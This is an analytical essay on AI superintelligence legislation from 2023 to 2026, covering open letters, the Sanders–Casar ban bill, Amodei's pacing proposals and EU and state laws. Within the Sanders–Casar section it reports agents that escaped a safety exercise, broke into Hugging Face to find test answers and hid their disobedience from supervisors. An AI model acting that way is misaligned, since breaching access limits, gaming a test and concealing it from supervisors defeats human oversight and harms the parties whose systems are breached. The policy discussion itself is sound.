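Laws on enhancement take most of their terms from medicine, which has long had lists of diseases and standards of proof. Legislators worried about superintelligence had no comparable source, so they borrowed terms from open letters. Campaigners write these letters to attract signatures, and wording that thousands of people will sign is usually too vague to define a crime.

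### From open letters to the Senate

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company that year. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the statement, which was easier to sign because it didn't call for any specific action.

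The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is more exact. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it.

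Well over 100,000 people signed. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The condition about public support matters to people like Émile Torres, who might reject superintelligence however safe it became. Without that support, the ban would remain in place even if scientists were satisfied.

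With the statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults. 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The combined 64% hides a large disagreement, because people who want proof would accept a proven system that the others would still forbid. The caution seems to be lasting, since 63% of respondents to a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

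In March 2026, the drafting office of the U.S. Senate (2026) prepared a bill for Bernie Sanders. Its findings quote the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, including both of the statement's conditions. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) the next day. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Findings only record why Congress is acting, so quoting the letters did not yet turn their demands into rules, and a senator could have voted for the bill solely out of concern about electricity costs.

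In July, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them had signed by September. They summarise Good's loop, saying that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, though they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. These tools might include ways to check how much computing power a rival is using. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that this would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

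Someone could have signed the 2023 statement simply because they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, but anyone who signed the July letter presumably thought a takeoff was possible.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that does contain a rule. They cited a recent security failure, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors and tried to hide it.

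Sanders and Casar introduced the full text on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on what it calls advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many, so the pause would stop companies from building new models even on the scale of the best from 2023.

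It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

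The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement about how a ban could end. The statement's signatories wanted a ban that scientists and the public could eventually lift. Sanders and Casar attached conditions only to the pause, and those conditions concern the regulator's readiness rather than scientific agreement or public support. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but the bill doesn't specify when it should consider doing so.

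Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns against the dangers of superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

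### How the bill defines superintelligence

Stan reports that, under the text, a system counts as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Much of this language seems to have come from an earlier bill. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. It defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics together. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September introduces its definition in almost the same words.

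| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Outperforming all humans significantly on essentially all cognitive tasks | A ban until scientists and the public agree |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Working alone for long periods towards broad goals, *and* matching or exceeding humans in most domains, *and* possibly altering itself in ways that escape control | Testing, and a plan for Congress |
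| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | Matching or exceeding humans across a broad range of domains, *or* being able to disempower humanity | A permanent ban |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of 23 September 2026 | Exceeding humans in most domains, *or* being able to destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban |

The sponsors apparently narrowed the performance test between the summary and the bill. A system now has to exceed people instead of matching them, and in most domains instead of a broad range. That is an improvement, but the test still doesn't specify which people the system has to beat. The leading models of 2026 already do better than an average adult on most written tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but often do worse than professionals working in their own field, as in Epoch's tests. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore each find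 respectable experts to support their case. A court would also struggle to decide what counts as "most" cognitive tasks, because nobody has a list of them all.

The danger test avoids these problems but creates a worse one, because no one can prove conclusively that a machine can disempower humanity until it has done so.

Sanders and Casar's bill therefore also bans systems that show any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. The capacity for self-modification alone is enough to make a system illegal under this bill, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counted a system as superintelligent only if it had a version of that trait and two others.

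### The objection that the ban covers today's AI

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, objects that the precursor clause would outlaw AI already in use. He cites the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The clause lists both traits, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Deploying includes using the system inside a company. He adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

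Schlangen is right about the wording. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed spare narrow tools such as AlphaFold, but the general models that most people use would be at risk of a ban. Sanders and Casar could reply that they want to stop those models only until someone makes them safe, and their summary does have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. In that case, they should write into the bill that a model becomes legal again once the department is satisfied, and stop presenting the measure as a ban on something that does not yet exist.

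A law could keep today's models legal by applying only to systems that have several traits at once, as Hawley and Blumenthal do, but it might then apply too late. If deception were one of the traits, a company could automate all its AI research with a system that showed no sign of it, and the takeoff would be under way before the law applied.

The law could also put a number on "greatly accelerate". It might apply when the department finds that AI makes a laboratory's research three times as fast as its staff could manage alone. Companies would at least know where the limit was. But researchers who have tried to measure this speed-up disagree, and much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves, which would have a strong reason to report a figure below the limit.

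The most promising approach is to regulate what people do with a model rather than whether it counts as superintelligent. A law could forbid companies from letting AI design and train a successor without human approval at specified stages. Prosecutors would have to prove what a company did, as in other cases, and nobody would need to define superintelligence. Casar moved in this direction in November, when he suggested a "skinny bill" against uncontrolled recursive self-improvement that might attract some Republicans. Such a law would be hard to enforce because the work happens on a company's own computers, where only someone inside the company can see it.

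### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei published three policy essays in 2026, each more specific than the last. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a giant in *The Lord of the Rings*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, joint governance of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

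Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a federal law.

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.

2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models.

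3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.

4. *A speed limit.* A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed. An agency could extend it.

5. *Pacing the frontier.* Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

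He also wants the government to have a defined process, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions, for blocking a release or even internal training when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get ahead and that companies can build AI safely.

The first three principles resemble the regulation of aircraft or drugs. Lawmakers who thought a takeoff impossible could still adopt them out of concern about cyberattacks. The speed limit makes sense only as a response to Good's loop. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write data filters and make chips run more efficiently, without worrying anyone, but that a model that built its successor without human involvement would be dangerous. He needs to draw a line between the two. A waiting period is a convenient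 choice because officials only have to check dates once they have decided which models are "significantly" more capable.

### How much time a wait would buy

The growth model from the section on takeoff helps explain the appeal of a waiting period. If k is 0.5 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, the tenth takes only about 16 days. Suppose each doubling arrives as one new model, and a 90-day wait adds three months to each. The wait lengthens the first doubling from 12 months to 15, but the tenth from half a month to three and a half. All ten take about 70 months instead of 40, and no later doubling can take less than three months.

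Waiting three months before using new models for AI research matters most if a takeoff is happening. If the models barely help with that research, a company loses almost nothing by waiting. This makes the proposal attractive to people who disagree about whether a takeoff is likely.

But the sum overstates the delay because it leaves out the research that the previous model and the human staff do during the wait. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model Jaffe and Sherburn used, accounts for that research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's median estimates for two milestones.

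| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures assume that a company applies the wait throughout a takeoff. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes, generously, that the wait covers every small improvement. A company that released many slightly better models, none of them "significantly" better, might hardly wait at all.

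Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The delay lasts at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods in the meantime and can use them when training starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also comes from a model built to describe a takeoff, so someone who doubts that a takeoff is coming has little reason to trust its precision. Even without that estimate, a company that postpones one training run while its research continues hasn't stopped most of what makes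 AI better.

Olle Häggström, who objected to Bostrom's case for speed, can hardly find words for the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of a takeoff from its most dangerous stage, so the waits would total at most 84 days. He had earlier compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing to do is stop the car.

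Lifland agrees that Anthropic should do much more, but welcomes the practice it will gain with a waiting period. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research immediately to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a shared slowdown. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and he relies much less on international agreement. If Lifland is right, no waiting period that one country imposes on itself will be enough. Their dispute, like Bostrom's calculation, depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

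### Regulatory capture and the question of who decides

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules only the largest companies can afford. Others had already wondered about Anthropic's motives. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics may read such warnings as business strategy. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) called the September appeal dubious and analysed it as self-deception.

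Parts of the plan fit Sacks's charge. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a universal speed limit might keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the top. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though the rise may have had other causes.

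Other parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. The waiting period is hardest on whichever company has the best model. Companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei asking for the opposite on both points: he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and thinks companies that comply should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A legislator could address the rest of Sacks's complaint by exempting small developers, without judging Amodei's motives.

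David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, asks who should decide. At present, company executives mostly do. Amodei chose the 14 days, and he can end the experiment when he likes. In February 2026, Anthropic had already loosened its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Casar makes the same point about the whole industry, arguing that no other business regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk.

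Moving the decision to a government department does not settle Karpf's question, because presidents choose the heads of departments. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He seems to agree with the people who want to ban superintelligence that it would be decisive, but he concludes that America should reach it first. A Department of Artificial Intelligence under such a president could staff itself quickly, write permissive rules and end the pause. The bill leaves out the 2025 statement's condition of public support, which was meant for this situation.

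### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting the fear of losing control of AI into binding law. Its preamble mentions models that might copy themselves or train other models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, the same threshold that would trigger Sanders and Casar's pause. Under the Act, a company that passes this threshold may continue training but must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

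The July 2025 code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. It requires them to consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists self-improvement among its possible causes. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each risk they will not accept. Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they obey the Act.

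California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

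Developers must report when a model deceives them to get round their controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Such an incident would have sounded like science fiction to most legislators in 2003. The Hugging Face break-in began in a safety exercise, so whether a case like it must be reported could depend on what the exercise was designed to produce, which lawyers could dispute at length. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

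New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Neither state requires developers to get a licence, pause or wait.

An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give the federal government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said that this was voluntary. The government's most forceful action that year came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its next release at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The models had not failed any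 standard set by statute, so neither company could know in advance what would satisfy officials.

This disrupted Anthropic's customers more than any step Amodei has volunteered to take, and the argument about takeoff played little part in it. Officials used a law meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Their action affected who could use Anthropic's finished models, not how quickly the company could build the next ones.

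### Which measures depend on a takeoff

We can see where the idea of a takeoff matters by asking whether each policy measure would still make sense if AI could never speed up AI research.

| Measure | In force in December 2026? | Would it make sense without a takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter's tools for slowing automated research | No | No |
| Amodei's waiting period | Only Anthropic's 14 days | No |
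| Sanders and Casar's ban | No | Partly, for the traits that concern hacking and weapons |
| Amodei's assessments, audits and evaluators | Partly, by choice | Yes |
| The EU code on loss of control | Yes | Mostly |
| California's and New York's laws | California's only | Yes |
| Export controls on finished models | Yes | Yes |

No legislature has passed the measures that depend most on a takeoff. One explanation is that a break-in, a stolen model or a death leaves evidence that a regulator can use, while an accelerating research programme looks from outside like a company doing well. Lawmakers may instead doubt the argument for a takeoff, but the first explanation is simpler.

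Supporters have also attached the idea to more popular causes. In its summary of her March 2026 bill, the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lists rules to protect children from chatbots just before a programme to test AI for loss of control, which closely follows Hawley and Blumenthal's. Members could vote for the whole bill because of the child-protection rules. Common Dreams reports that two House centrists introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Despite its title, the bill deals with ordinary computer security and calls for voluntary guidelines from the government's standards agency on using AI agents safely.

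The U.S. Congress has passed one measure that directly addresses AI beyond the human level. *S. 2604* (2025), introduced by the Republican senator Mike Rounds, would have required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, and Congress put a version of it into the annual defence act that December. Like Brad Sherman's clause in the nanotechnology act of 2003, the measure requires study of the subject but imposes no restrictions.

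Any takeoff would probably begin inside a company, with a model that no customer had yet used. Most of the laws in force apply chiefly when a company releases a model, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers models kept for a company's own research. California's law, however, requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. The state can fine a company that misleads it about the danger, but it can't order the company to stop using the model.
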